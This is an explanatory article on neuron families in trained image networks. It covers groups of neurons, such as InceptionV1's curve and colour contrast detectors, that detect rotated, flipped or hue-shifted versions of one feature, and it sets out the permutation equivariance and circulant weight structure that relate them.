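# Neuron families and equivariance between neurons in neural networks

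## What is a neuron family, and in what sense is it equivariant?

A neuron family is a set of neurons in a trained neural network that detect transformed versions of the same feature, such as a curve at different angles or an animal head facing left and right. The best-studied example is in InceptionV1, a network from 2014 that sorts photographs into categories. One of its early layers contains ten neurons that respond to curved lines and boundaries and differ only in the orientation of the curve they detect. As a picture of a curve slowly rotates, one neuron stops firing while the next one starts. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, plotted the responses of all ten against the angle and found a bell-shaped bump around each neuron's preferred orientation.

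Nobody designed InceptionV1 so that activity would pass from neuron to neuron in a regular way as the image turns. Its training rewarded only correct category labels, and none of those labels describes the orientation of a curve. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe the pattern as a form of equivariance, a term from group theory, and report at least some of it in every model trained on natural images that they had studied.

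### Neurons, features and groups

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. In InceptionV1 that function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. Curve detectors fire rarely. The one that Cammarata and colleagues examined most closely fired in about 11% of cases.

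InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. Each filter produces a map of activations, one for each position. Researchers usually count the filter as one neuron and the map as that neuron's activations at different positions. The count of ten curve detectors follows this convention.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) identify features with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest direction. For curves, the feature nearly coincides with a single neuron, which is one reason curves make a good first example.

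The transformations come from a group, which is a set where applying any two members in succession has the same effect as applying a single member, and where every member can be undone by a member of the set. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. A group acts on images when each member g takes an image x to an image gx, and applying two members in succession has the same effect as applying their combination. The orbit of an image is the set of images that the group's members produce from it. Under these four rotations, a picture of an arc has an orbit of four pictures.

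*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) defines invariance and equivariance. A function f is invariant to a transformation t if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged, so that f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x. It is equivariant if f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)) for every x, where t′ is some fixed transformation of the output. Invariance is the special case in which t′ leaves the output unchanged. In general, t′ need not resemble t, so rotating the input can correspond to shifting the output sideways.

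Stated that broadly, equivariance is cheap. Quiroga and colleagues point out that t′ is bound to exist whenever f is invertible, because one can always recover the input, transform it and apply f again. They add that convolutional networks are approximately invertible. So the bare statement that a layer is equivariant to rotation tells you very little, since t′ could be a hopelessly complicated function. Neuron families are interesting because for them t′ is about as simple as it could be. It only reorders the neurons:

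f(gx) = P_g f(x)

Here f(x) is the list of activations of the family's members, and P_g is a permutation matrix, a square array of zeros and ones that reorders the entries of a list. P_g depends on the transformation g but not on the image.

### Four detectors, one quarter turn

Take four idealised curve detectors with preferred orientations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Show them a curve at 0 degrees, and suppose that they respond with

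(0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.2).

The first detector matches the curve, its two neighbours are a quarter turn off and respond weakly, and the opposite one is silent. Now rotate the image by 90 degrees. The second detector faces exactly what the first one faced before, so it takes over the value 0.9. The third takes over the second's value, the fourth the third's, and the first the fourth's:

(0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0).

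The same four numbers have moved along by one place, with the last wrapping around to the front. The matrix that does this is

```
0 0 0 1
1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0
```

Applying it again gives the list (0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2), the response to a half turn. Four applications restore the original list, just as four quarter turns restore the original image. The matrices combine in the same way as the rotations.

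In the example, the set of four detectors is equivariant under this definition, but no single detector is. None is invariant either, since the first one's activation drops from 0.9 to 0.2. Cohen and Welling (2016) similarly point out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that if an ordinary convolutional network learns rotated copies of a filter, the stack of activation maps is equivariant although the individual maps are not. The sum of the four activations in the example is invariant. It is 1.3 before and after the turn, so a later neuron that weights all four equally responds the same way to each orientation.

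The equation must also hold for every image, which is a much stronger condition than holding for one curve. It requires all the members to be rotated copies of one template. If a₀ is the detector at 0 degrees, the detector at angle g must satisfy a_g(x) = a₀(g⁻¹x), so its response to any image equals the template's response to that image rotated back by g. Two neurons that satisfy this on clean drawings of arcs but not on photographs of fur do not meet the condition.

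With ten detectors at equal intervals, the group is Z₁₀, the ten rotations by multiples of 36 degrees. Olah and colleagues define f as the vector of ten activations at one position in the image, and let g rotate the image around that position. If the image rotates around another point, the curve also moves, so the activity shifts to a different position on the map as well as to a different neuron.

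A turn of 20 degrees has no exact counterpart among the ten, because the curve then lies between two preferred orientations. The neurons for both orientations respond partially, and no reordering of the old activations gives the new ones. Because physical rotation is continuous, a finite family can match it exactly only at a finite number of angles.

### Why a line comes back sooner than a curve

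A line looks the same after a 180-degree turn, so a line detector rotated by 180 degrees is the same detector. A curve detector repeats only after a full 360 degrees, because a half turn swaps the arc's inside and outside.

The transformations that leave a feature unchanged form a group called its stabiliser. The number of distinct versions of the feature equals the number of transformations in the full group divided by the number in the stabiliser. For the eight rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, this gives the following counts.

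| Feature | Turns that leave it unchanged | Distinct detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0° | 8 |
| Line | 0°, 180° | 4 |
| Cross-hatching | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 2 |
| Circle | all eight | 1 |

An invariant neuron, such as the circle detector in the last row, is a family with only one member. Olah and colleagues mention families in InceptionV1 that repeat after a rotation of 180 degrees, and hatch-texture detectors that repeat after 90.

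Stabilisers can also mix two kinds of transformation. InceptionV1 has neurons that detect one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Rotating such a pattern by 180 degrees swaps the two colours, and shifting every hue by 180 degrees around the colour wheel swaps them back. Doing both leaves the pattern unchanged, so four orientations combined with four evenly spaced hues give eight different detectors, not sixteen.

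The formal literature labels neurons this way. *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks* (2018) studies networks in which each layer has one neuron for each element of G/H, where G is the group and H is the stabiliser. Each element of G/H is the set of all transformations that take the template to the same version. For a line, rotations by 45 and 225 degrees belong to the same element. The paper's main theorem is that such a network is equivariant if and only if every linear map between its layers is a generalised convolution, which constrains how the weights repeat.

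Trained neurons do not always fit neatly into one row of the table. Cammarata and colleagues found curve detectors in four consecutive layers of InceptionV1. In the two layers before the one with the ten curve detectors, the detectors also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, so they are somewhere between curve detectors and line detectors. Cammarata and colleagues call this secondary response an echo, and it is gone by the layer with the ten.

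### Translation, where the copies come built in

Convolutional networks have translation symmetry by design. They apply the same filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts the activation map by the same amount. Cohen and Welling derive that a shift followed by a convolution equals the convolution followed by the shift, and note that the argument fails for rotation.

If we count a filter at each position as a separate neuron, its copies across the image form a large family related by translation. These copies are identical because the architecture makes them share one set of weights. The ten curve detectors have separate weights that the architecture doesn't tie together, but they became approximate rotations of one another during training. A fully connected network has no shared filters, so it has to learn translated copies too. Olah and colleagues note that when such a network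 is trained on images, its first layer learns many copies of the same edge-like filters at different positions, orientations and scales.

Even designed equivariance is inexact in practice, so it would be odd to hold a learned family to a stricter standard. Pooling and striding, which shrink the maps, disturb equivariance, and so do the borders of the image. According to *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks with Equivariance* (2024), conventional convolutional networks are only approximately translation equivariant because the input is finite and has corner pixels.

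### Where real families depart from the definition

Some neuron families have missing members, which Olah and colleagues call "holes". The ten curve detectors have holes, which Cammarata and colleagues report as two large angular gaps on one side of the circle and smaller ones on the other. In the worked example, without the detector at 90 degrees, the response to the first image is (0.9, 0, 0.2), and after the quarter turn it is (0.2, 0.2, 0). No reordering turns one list into the other, because the largest activation would have moved to the missing detector.

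Uneven spacing is a milder problem. If a detector sits at 80 degrees when it should sit at 90, a quarter turn leaves the curve slightly off the detector's preferred angle, and the activation might be 0.8 instead of 0.9. Individual neurons are also rather brittle. When Cammarata and colleagues varied artificial curves in small steps, barely perceptible changes in angle or curvature sometimes moved an activation by several standard deviations. For a real family, then, f(gx) = P_g f(x) is an approximation, and it makes sense to compare its error with the error unrelated neurons would give.

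A deeper departure from strict equivariance is that some of the transformations don't behave like rotations. InceptionV1 has pairs of neurons for short-snouted and long-snouted versions of the same dog head. Lengthening a snout is not an operation on pixels as rotation is, because the result depends on what the dog looks like. It also composes poorly. Repeated lengthening eventually produces something that is no longer a dog, which the network has no dog detector for, and it never returns to the short snout as repeated rotation returns to the starting angle. Scale has some of the same problems. Enlargement is a well-defined operation on an image, but a network has a largest and a smallest detector, and Olah and colleagues find that the scaled copies usually lie in different layers.

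They count these cases as equivariance in a loose sense, which seems reasonable as long as they make clear that the sense is loose. A pair of snout detectors supports the claim that two neurons differ along one dimension, but not the full equation, because nobody has specified what g does to an arbitrary photograph.

### Ideas that are easy to confuse with a family

Permutations of neurons also appear elsewhere in neural network theory, with a different meaning. A network with one hidden layer computes y = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is the activation function. If we reorder the hidden neurons with any permutation matrix P, and reorder the outgoing weights to match, the output becomes W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x). Since σ acts on each neuron separately, P passes through it and cancels with Pᵀ, so the output is still y. This holds for every permutation and every network of this form,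 including untrained ones with random weights, simply because the numbering of hidden neurons is arbitrary. In a neuron family, the weights stay fixed and a change to the input reorders the activations, which is an empirical finding about that particular network.

Similar neurons can also recur in separately trained networks, which Olah and colleagues call universality in *Zoom In*. They show curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image models with different architectures, but describe their evidence as anecdotal. Universality relates neurons in different networks that respond alike to the same image, whereas a family relates neurons in one network, where one neuron responds to an image as another does to a transformed copy. A whole family can recur across networks, as the curve detectors apparently do, but either property could occur without the other.

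The word "family" is also imprecise. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines it as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, but doesn't specify what counts as a variation. It helps to reserve "family" for sets of neurons related by a transformation and to use "neuron type" for neurons that merely have a similar role. For example, InceptionV1's neurons for circles, spirals and S-shapes all draw on curve detectors and detect simple shapes, but they are a type because no transformation turns circles in general into spirals. In a language model, a neuron for French text and a neuron for computer code might both indicate the kind of document being processed, and they would also be a type unless someone could name a transformation that relates them.

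If ten neurons form a family, we can study one and predict what each of the other nine will respond to, and how strongly, when we rotate any given stimulus. Knowing only that neurons are of the same type doesn't let us make such specific predictions.

### When a feature is not a neuron

Members of a family often don't have neurons to themselves, contrary to the assumption made so far. *Zoom In* describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

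Superposition is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Three features can share just two numbers if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The measurement along the first direction is 1 when the first feature is present alone and −0.5 when another one is, which a ReLU turns into zero. When the first feature occurs with one of the others, the measurement is 0.5, so the first feature looks half present. Superposition therefore works better for features that seldom occur together. *Zoom In* describes a car feature that has its own neuron in one layer and is spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs in the next.

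To pull such features apart, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, writes the idea as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the vector of activations, b a constant vector, dᵢ a learned direction and fᵢ(x) the strength of that direction for the given input. The training penalises large strengths as well as errors of reconstruction, so that only a few of the fᵢ are active at once. There are more directions than neurons, eight times as many in Gorton's SAE for the curve layer, and researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature.

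Applying the method to the curve detectors, Gorton found directions that match the known curve neurons and others that respond to curves in several of the gaps. InceptionV1 also has "double curve" neurons, which fire for two quite different orientations. The method split one of these mainly into three features, two for single curves and one still for a double curve. As Gorton raised the penalty on large feature strengths, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve ones grew, which suggests that the double curve was an artefact of the method. Gorton presents these as early examples, not a systematic survey, but they indicate that a family that looks incomplete among neurons can be more nearly complete among features. The definition still applies if f(x) lists feature strengths instead of neuron activations.

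In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) go further and question whether a list is the right object. Their method represents a concept with a small block of directions, where an SAE uses one. In InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for curves of every orientation, and the activations inside it traced a closed loop as the curve turned. This loop is a feature manifold, a continuous curve or surface in activation space along which a feature varies. They conclude that the neurons and the SAE features both show one continuous structure in fragments, and that the large number of SAE features is an artefact of the tool.

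That conclusion is more convincing for SAE features than for neurons. The number of SAE directions depends on settings that the researcher chooses, whereas the ten curve neurons are units of the network, each with its own weights and ReLU. The two descriptions are also compatible. If rotation moves a point around a loop, and a set of neurons responds at evenly spaced places along it, then a rotation that moves the point by one space shifts each neuron's activation to the next neuron, which is the permutation P_g again.

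### Neurons in a language model

Most language models are transformers, and their neurons need a slightly different description. A transformer divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintains a vector for each token, called the residual stream, to which one layer after another adds its results. The neurons sit in the MLP layers, short for multilayer perceptron. In the standard design each neuron has an input vector w_in and an output vector w_out. For a residual-stream vector r, its activation is

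a = σ(w_in · r + b)

where b is a constant, and the layer then adds a · w_out to the residual stream. The input vector determines which contexts make the neuron fire. The output vector determines what firing does to later layers and to the prediction of the next token. Many recent models use a gated version, in which a neuron has two input vectors and multiplies the results together.

Whether some transformer neurons form a family depends primarily on their activations, and therefore on their input vectors. Neurons could detect systematically related things but have unrelated effects, or the reverse. An MLP layer applies the same weights to every token, so each neuron is automatically copied across positions in the text, much as neurons in a convolutional network are copied across positions in an image.

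## Which families have been found in image models?

Most of the documented families come from the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. In 2020 and 2021 its contributors, many of them at OpenAI, tried to understand InceptionV1 by going through its roughly 10,000 neurons one at a time. The early articles concentrated on the first five layers (conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b), which have 1,056 neurons in total. The ten curve detectors are in mixed3b.

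| Family | Layer | Size | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor filters and colour contrast detectors | conv2d0 | 85% of the layer together | Rotation; for colour contrast, also hue |
| Line detectors | conv2d2 | About 25% of the layer | Rotation, repeating after 180° |
| High-low frequency detectors | mixed3a | 15 neurons | Rotation, repeating after 360° |
| Curve detectors | mixed3b | 10 neurons | Rotation, repeating after 360° |
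| Circle detectors | conv2d2 to mixed4a | One very small detector in conv2d2, larger ones later | Scale |
| Colour centre-surround detectors | Up to the seventh or eighth layer | Several hues | Hue |
| Dog heads, S-curves, a human beside an animal | Middle layers | Pairs | Horizontal flip |

### Edges, lines and textures

In the first layer, conv2d0, 85% of the filters detect either lines or contrasting colours in various orientations, according to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter article about the thread's survey of early vision. The line detectors are Gabor filters, patches of parallel light and dark bands that respond to an edge or stripe at a particular angle.

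Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. If a filter has one light band next to one dark band, reversing the signs is the same as a half turn, so rotation accounts for the pair. If it has a light band between two dark ones, a half turn leaves it unchanged, and only swapping light and dark produces its negative. So even the simplest neurons in the network vary under more than one transformation.

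Some neurons in conv2d1 are excited by both members of such a pair. These "complex Gabor" neurons respond to an edge at a given angle whichever side is dark, even if the edge shifts slightly. Their family therefore repeats after 180 degrees, as does the family of line detectors that makes up about a quarter of conv2d2. That layer also contains the first small curve detectors, along with detectors for corners and for lines that spread apart.

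These percentages count neurons of a type, which is a looser category than a family. A quarter of conv2d2 may detect lines, but those neurons are not necessarily evenly spaced rotations of one template, since they could also differ in the length or thickness of the line. The families that researchers examined most closely are much smaller. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b and the fifteen high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a together make up about 2.4% of the 1,056 neurons.

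High-low frequency detectors respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse or smooth one on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gives the example of a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. They often fire at the edge of an object, but also at changes in texture that don't mark an object's edge, such as the text of a watermark.

To measure each neuron's orientation, the researchers generated patterns that were fine on one side and coarse on the other, and varied their angle and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. A half turn swaps the fine side with the coarse side, so the family repeats only after 360 degrees. Many of the boundary detectors in the next layer respond about equally whichever side is fine, so their responses repeat after 180 degrees.

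The family of neurons that detect changes in spatial frequency is good evidence that the researchers weren't only finding what they expected. Nobody on the project had expected these neurons, whereas curve detectors are obviously useful for vision and neuroscientists had already found them in animal brains. The researchers noticed the neurons while working through the layer, and only afterwards found that they detected the same feature at different orientations.

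### Colour contrast, where hue and rotation interact

Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, so rotating a detector by 180 degrees has the same effect as shifting all its hues by 180 degrees. We can label each detector (hue, orientation), where the orientation is the direction of the side on which that hue appears. If red is at 0 degrees on the colour wheel, cyan is at 180, and right is direction 0, then the detector for red on the right and cyan on the left is (0, 0).

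In this notation, Olah and colleagues write the overlap between the two transformations as

(hue + 180, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180).

This table shows the sixteen labels for four hues and four orientations, with one letter for each of the eight detectors.

| Named hue | Right (0°) | Top (90°) | Left (180°) | Bottom (270°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red (0°) | A | B | C | D |
| Yellow-green (90°) | E | F | G | H |
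| Cyan (180°) | C | D | A | B |
| Violet (270°) | G | H | E | F |

The bottom half repeats the top half, moved two places sideways, so Olah and colleagues draw the family with orientation covering all 360 degrees and hue covering only 180. Continuing past the bottom of their chart leads back to the top, half a turn further along in orientation.

The number of detectors isn't always half the number of labels. Suppose we name only three hues, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and keep the four orientations. No two of these hues are opposites, so all twelve labels refer to different detectors. Adding the three opposite hues gives 24 labels but no new detectors, because each new label is a second name for one of the original twelve. A researcher who expected one detector per label would wrongly conclude that half of a complete family was missing.

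The overlap also gives a half turn of the image and a 180-degree hue shift the same permutation matrix. In the table, a quarter turn carries activity from A to B, then to C, D and back to A. A 90-degree hue shift carries it from A to E, then to C, G and back to A. Two steps of either kind take A to C, and the results also match for every other letter. Nobody could tell from this family's activations alone which of the two changes had happened to the image. If both happen, the activations don't change.

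Colour centre-surround detectors respond to one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it. Rotation leaves this pattern unchanged, so members of the family differ only in hue, and four evenly spaced hues give four detectors. A 180-degree hue shift swaps the centre and surrounding colours. Olah and colleagues found units of this kind as late as the seventh or eighth layer.

From mixed3a onwards, many colour detectors compare a colour with the absence of colour, whereas the earlier ones mostly compare it with its near-opposite. If a detector for red on the right and grey on the left is rotated by a half turn, the grey moves to the right. No shift of hue can do that, because grey has no hue. Four hues and four orientations would now give sixteen different detectors. A neuron that detects colour of any hue against grey would vary only in orientation, so four neurons would cover the four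 orientations.

### Size, mirror images and looser pairs

Circle detectors vary in size. InceptionV1 has a single very small one in conv2d2, small ones in mixed3a and large ones in mixed4a. Neurons in early layers receive input from only a small patch of the image, which can't contain a large circle. Mixed4a also has four larger-scale high-low frequency detectors, so that family varies in both orientation and size.

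Scale families fit the definition awkwardly because their members are in different layers, and the one-layer definition in *Zoom In* would exclude them. Writing f(gx) = P_g f(x) for circles would require combining activations from several layers into one list, and the typical sizes of those activations may differ for reasons unrelated to circles. These neurons may still detect the same feature at different scales, but scaling the image is unlikely to reorder their activations exactly.

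In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and horizontally flipped pairs become common. Olah and colleagues' examples include detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right, for S-shaped curves and their mirror images, and for a human to the left or right of an animal. Flipping an image twice restores it, so a family under flips alone can have at most two members. The family has only one member if the feature is its own mirror image, such as a face seen from the front.

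Early features also come in flipped versions, but these can be hard to distinguish from rotated ones. A simple arc is symmetrical about its middle, so its mirror image is the same arc at another angle, and a complete set of rotated curve detectors already contains every flipped one. An S-curve looks the same after a half turn, but no rotation produces its mirror image, so a pair of mirror-image S-curve detectors is evidence of reflection.

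The human-and-animal pair resembles the colour contrast detectors. Flipping the image puts the human on the other side, and so would swapping the human and the animal. The four possible descriptions of such a detector therefore cover only two distinct detectors. The comparison is only an analogy, because the swap is not an operation on pixels.

Olah and colleagues also list some looser variations. Besides the snout-length pairs, they mention human and dog versions of the same feature, and units that differ in camera perspective, which they found in a model trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. Moving a camera is a well-defined action, but the new picture depends on the scene's three-dimensional layout, including surfaces that the first picture doesn't show. So one can't compute gx from x alone, although one could photograph the same room from two positions and compare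 the activations.

In deeper layers, the transformations become fewer and harder to define, and the features become less geometrical. Olah and colleagues judge that the vast majority of features in early vision vary under rotation, hue, scale or some combination of these. By mixed3b there are more than a dozen categories, including early head detectors and many neurons with no simple description. The photographs that excite one neuron in mixed4a show that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Its shape preference makes it look like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responds at two other angles, but it would be a mistake to add it to the curve family on that basis.

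### What grouping by hand leaves uncertain

The researchers found these families mostly by eye. For each neuron, they examined the photographs that activated it most, its strongest weights, and a feature visualisation. A feature visualisation is an image that an algorithm builds from random noise by changing the pixels to make the neuron fire more. The researchers then placed neurons that seemed similar side by side. They spent months on some neurons and a few minutes on others.

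The survey's contributors described their categories as ad hoc. They suspected that some were real, but regarded many others as conveniences or low-confidence guesses. Dynamically Typed, which otherwise praises the survey, repeats its warning that the taxonomy might be somewhat arbitrary even if it helps humans.

If you group neurons by eye and look through 480 of them for one that resembles a rotated copy of another, you may well find one, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish how often you would find one by chance. The evidence is stronger for the curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors because researchers measured their responses to rotated stimuli. The flipped pairs and the looser variations rest more on visualisations and selected examples of circuits. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their hue examples for having straightforward weights, and that other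 neurons respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red.

The opposite mistake is also likely, because superposition can make a family seem to have gaps. This happened with the curve detectors, until Gorton recovered the missing ones.

Automatic labelling was not an obvious improvement at the time. One existing method matched each neuron with the labelled concept that correlated best with its activity. It matched one neuron in mixed3b with cats, but on inspection the neuron seemed to detect whiskers pointing left. The label "cat" omits the direction, which one would need to look for a partner that detects whiskers pointing right.

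Olah and colleagues tested the catalogue by making a prediction. They trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half the neurons had to come in sixteen rotated copies and the other half had to be unaffected by rotation. They didn't tune it, and its accuracy was very poor. But in the layer corresponding to mixed3b, it learned recognisable versions of several families from the ordinary network, including curve detectors, boundary detectors, detectors for parting fur, and "divot" detectors for sharp curves that stick out.

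The rotated copies in that experiment are not evidence, because the design forced them. The researchers also predicted which features would appear in the half with copies, and that prediction could have been wrong but was correct. They judged the match by eye, so the experiment gives moderate support to the catalogue's main rotational families, and it gives no evidence about flips or hue.

### Other image models

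The Circuits researchers reported that every model trained on natural images that they had studied by 2020 showed some equivariance. This is easiest to check in the first layer, where the weights apply directly to pixels and can be inspected by eye. Gabor filters and colour contrast detectors dominated the first layer of every vision model they examined. InceptionV1's first layer is rather messy, but Olah and colleagues show a cleaner one from another version of the network, in which many filters differ only in rotation, scale and hue. They attribute the difference to batch normalisation, a later technique that rescales activations during training.

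The best comparison across networks for a deeper layer is of high-low frequency detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports them in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 as well as InceptionV1. They appear 29% to 33% of the way through each network's sequence of layers. Their angles differ slightly between networks, but in each network the family covers the full circle. Each detector is an individual neuron, not a combination of neurons assembled to imitate the originals. The paper reports only three candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on scenes, for left-right, up-down and down-up changes, so the evidence is weaker across datasets than across architectures.

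Later researchers used clustering instead of inspection by hand, in networks whose design makes this easier. An ordinary convolutional filter covers a small square of the image and all the channels of the previous layer at once, so beyond the first layer it is hard to view as a picture. A depthwise-separable network splits this work into two steps. The first applies a separate small grid of weights, called a depthwise kernel, to each channel, and the second mixes the channels at each position separately. Each depthwise kernel can therefore be viewed as a small picture, however deep it is in the network.

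In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) clustered millions of these kernels from various trained models. Most fell into a few groups that resembled differences of Gaussians, which are smooth bumps with a wider or narrower bump subtracted. These patterns appeared in all layers. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, the same team extended the analysis to other datasets and image domains, and argued that deep kernels stay general, contrary to the usual view that they become specialised.

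*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (2025) reduces the set further. It concludes that most trained kernels can be made from one of just eight patterns by multiplying all the weights by one number and adding another. Networks that started with these eight patterns and kept them fixed during training reached over 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

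Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, compared the eight filters with formulas from classical image processing. One is a Gaussian blob and one sharpens the image. The other six approximate first derivatives, which measure how quickly brightness changes in some direction. Two of these are centred and four sit slightly to one side. The network was almost as accurate when the researchers replaced the learned filters with the idealised formulas.

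The kernels in a cluster are the same apart from their strength and a constant, while neurons in a family differ by a transformation such as rotation, so finding these clusters is not the same as finding neuron families at every depth. Also, in the network that Lindeberg and colleagues studied, a depthwise kernel's output goes into the mixing step before any activation function, so it is only one of the inputs used to compute a neuron's activation.

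The small number of patterns even suggests why rotated kernels might be unnecessary in these networks. If u is the horizontal derivative of a smoothed image at some point and v is the vertical one, the derivative in any direction θ is

u cos θ + v sin θ.

The mixing step can form this sum for as many directions as the network needs, so two kernels can do what might otherwise take ten. When the image turns 90 degrees anticlockwise, the pair (u, v) becomes (−v, u). This is equivariance, but it involves a change of sign as well as a reordering. For angles that aren't multiples of 90 degrees, each new value is a combination of u and v. Any neuron family in the strict sense would have to be among the neurons after the mixing step, and the clustering of kernels doesn't examine those neurons.

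All of these networks are convolutional. The depthwise networks in the last study borrow some design choices from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as tokens, but they still filter the image with kernels. In a vision transformer, attention carries information between patches and the MLP neurons act on each patch separately, so there are no depthwise kernels to cluster and the results on kernels don't carry over. Finding families in vision transformers would require measuring how the MLP neurons respond to transformed images.

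## How do the weights between families repeat?

Neurons in a family respond alike because the weights that feed them are alike. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found that when two pairs of neurons have the same relationship, the weights between them are nearly the same. For example, a curve detector for 90 degrees takes about as much input from the previous layer's 90-degree detector as the 180-degree one takes from the previous layer's 180-degree detector. They write the rule as

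W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

Here W(a → b) is the weight from neuron a to neuron b in the next layer. T is a transformation, such as a quarter turn, and T(a) is the family member that detects the transformed version of a's feature. Connected neurons that follow this rule form an equivariant circuit.

Convolutional networks obey the rule for translation by design, but nothing in InceptionV1's architecture forces it for rotation, hue or reflection.

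### Why the weight matrix is circulant

In a simple example, an early family and a late family are in consecutive layers, and each has detectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Neurons also have positions in the image, which we ignore for now. Late detector b adds up the activations of the early detectors, each multiplied by a weight W(a → b), where a is the early detector.

When the image rotates by a quarter turn, the activation of each early detector a moves to T(a). If the late family is equivariant, T(b) must now produce the sum that b produced before. It receives the same activations, but through the weights W(T(a) → T(b)). The two sums agree for every possible pattern of activations only if the weights follow the rule W(T(a) → T(b)) = W(a → b). If the early activations can't vary independently, weights that break this rule could also give the right sums.

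The weights form a square matrix with a row for each late detector and a column for each early one. Under the rule, each weight equals the one a step down and a step to the right, wrapping around at the edges. Each row is therefore the row above shifted one place to the right, which makes the matrix circulant. *Co-Attentive Equivariant Neural Networks* (Romero and Hoogendoorn, 2019) describes it as well known that a matrix is equivariant to cyclic shifts if and only if it is circulant. An n × n circulant matrix has only n independent weights, compared with n² for an unrestricted one.

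Suppose each late detector has a weight of 1 from the early detector with the same orientation, −0.5 from the opposite one, and 0 from the other two:

```
  1     0   -0.5    0
  0     1     0   -0.5
-0.5    0     1     0
  0   -0.5    0     1
```

The early activations from the first section's example were (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0.2). The first late detector computes 0.9 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.9, the second 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the third 0 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.45, and the fourth 0.1. The result is

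(0.9, 0.1, −0.45, 0.1).

After a quarter turn the early activations are (0.2, 0.9, 0.2, 0), and the same matrix gives

(0.1, 0.9, 0.1, −0.45).

These are the same four numbers, shifted by one place. The activation function acts on each number separately, so it preserves the pattern. For example, a ReLU turns the two lists into (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0). The late detectors must also have the same bias, the constant each neuron adds to its sum.

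The late family is more selective than the early one. The neighbouring detectors' response falls from 0.2 to 0.1, while the peak stays at 0.9. The negative weights also suppress echoes, the weak responses of early curve detectors to curves turned by 180 degrees. If the opposite early detector fired at 0.3 instead of 0, the opposite late detector's sum would be 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15, which the ReLU sets to zero. Weights like these may be why the echo is gone by mixed3b.

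### The grids turn as well

In a convolutional network, the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each position of the early neuron relative to the late one. A rotation of the image changes these positions as well as the neurons' orientations. If r is the rotation and u is a relative position, the rule becomes

W(a → b) at u = W(T(a) → T(b)) at ru.

So each grid along a diagonal of the matrix is a rotated copy of the one before. Suppose the curve at 0 degrees runs roughly horizontally. The grid that connects the early 0-degree detector to the late one might have positive weights along the middle row, and the grid for the two 90-degree detectors would have them along the middle column:

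```
0 0 0        0 1 0
1 1 1   →    0 1 0
0 0 0        0 1 0
```

InceptionV1 uses 5×5 grids of weights for its curve detectors. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues show that the strong positive weights between matching detectors form the shape of the curve itself, so a late detector sums the evidence for a curve at several places along its path. The grids are partly a simplification, because InceptionV1 compresses its channels with 1×1 filters before applying the larger filters, and the researchers multiplied the two steps together, leaving out the ReLU between them.

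With four detectors in each layer and 5×5 grids, there are 16 grids and 400 weights, but the rule leaves only four grids, or 100 weights, independent. The rule can hold exactly for quarter turns because a square grid turned by 90 degrees lands on itself. A turn of 36 degrees, the angle between neighbors in an evenly spaced family of ten, moves most weights to points between the grid's cells, so even an ideal family could only approximate the rule.

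### From invariant neurons to a family

Many connections involve an invariant neuron, which is a family with one member. If a is invariant, T(a) = a, so the rule requires the grids of weights from a to the members of the next family to be rotated copies of one another. If the grids were 1×1, every member would receive the same input from a, and none would respond more strongly to one orientation than another.

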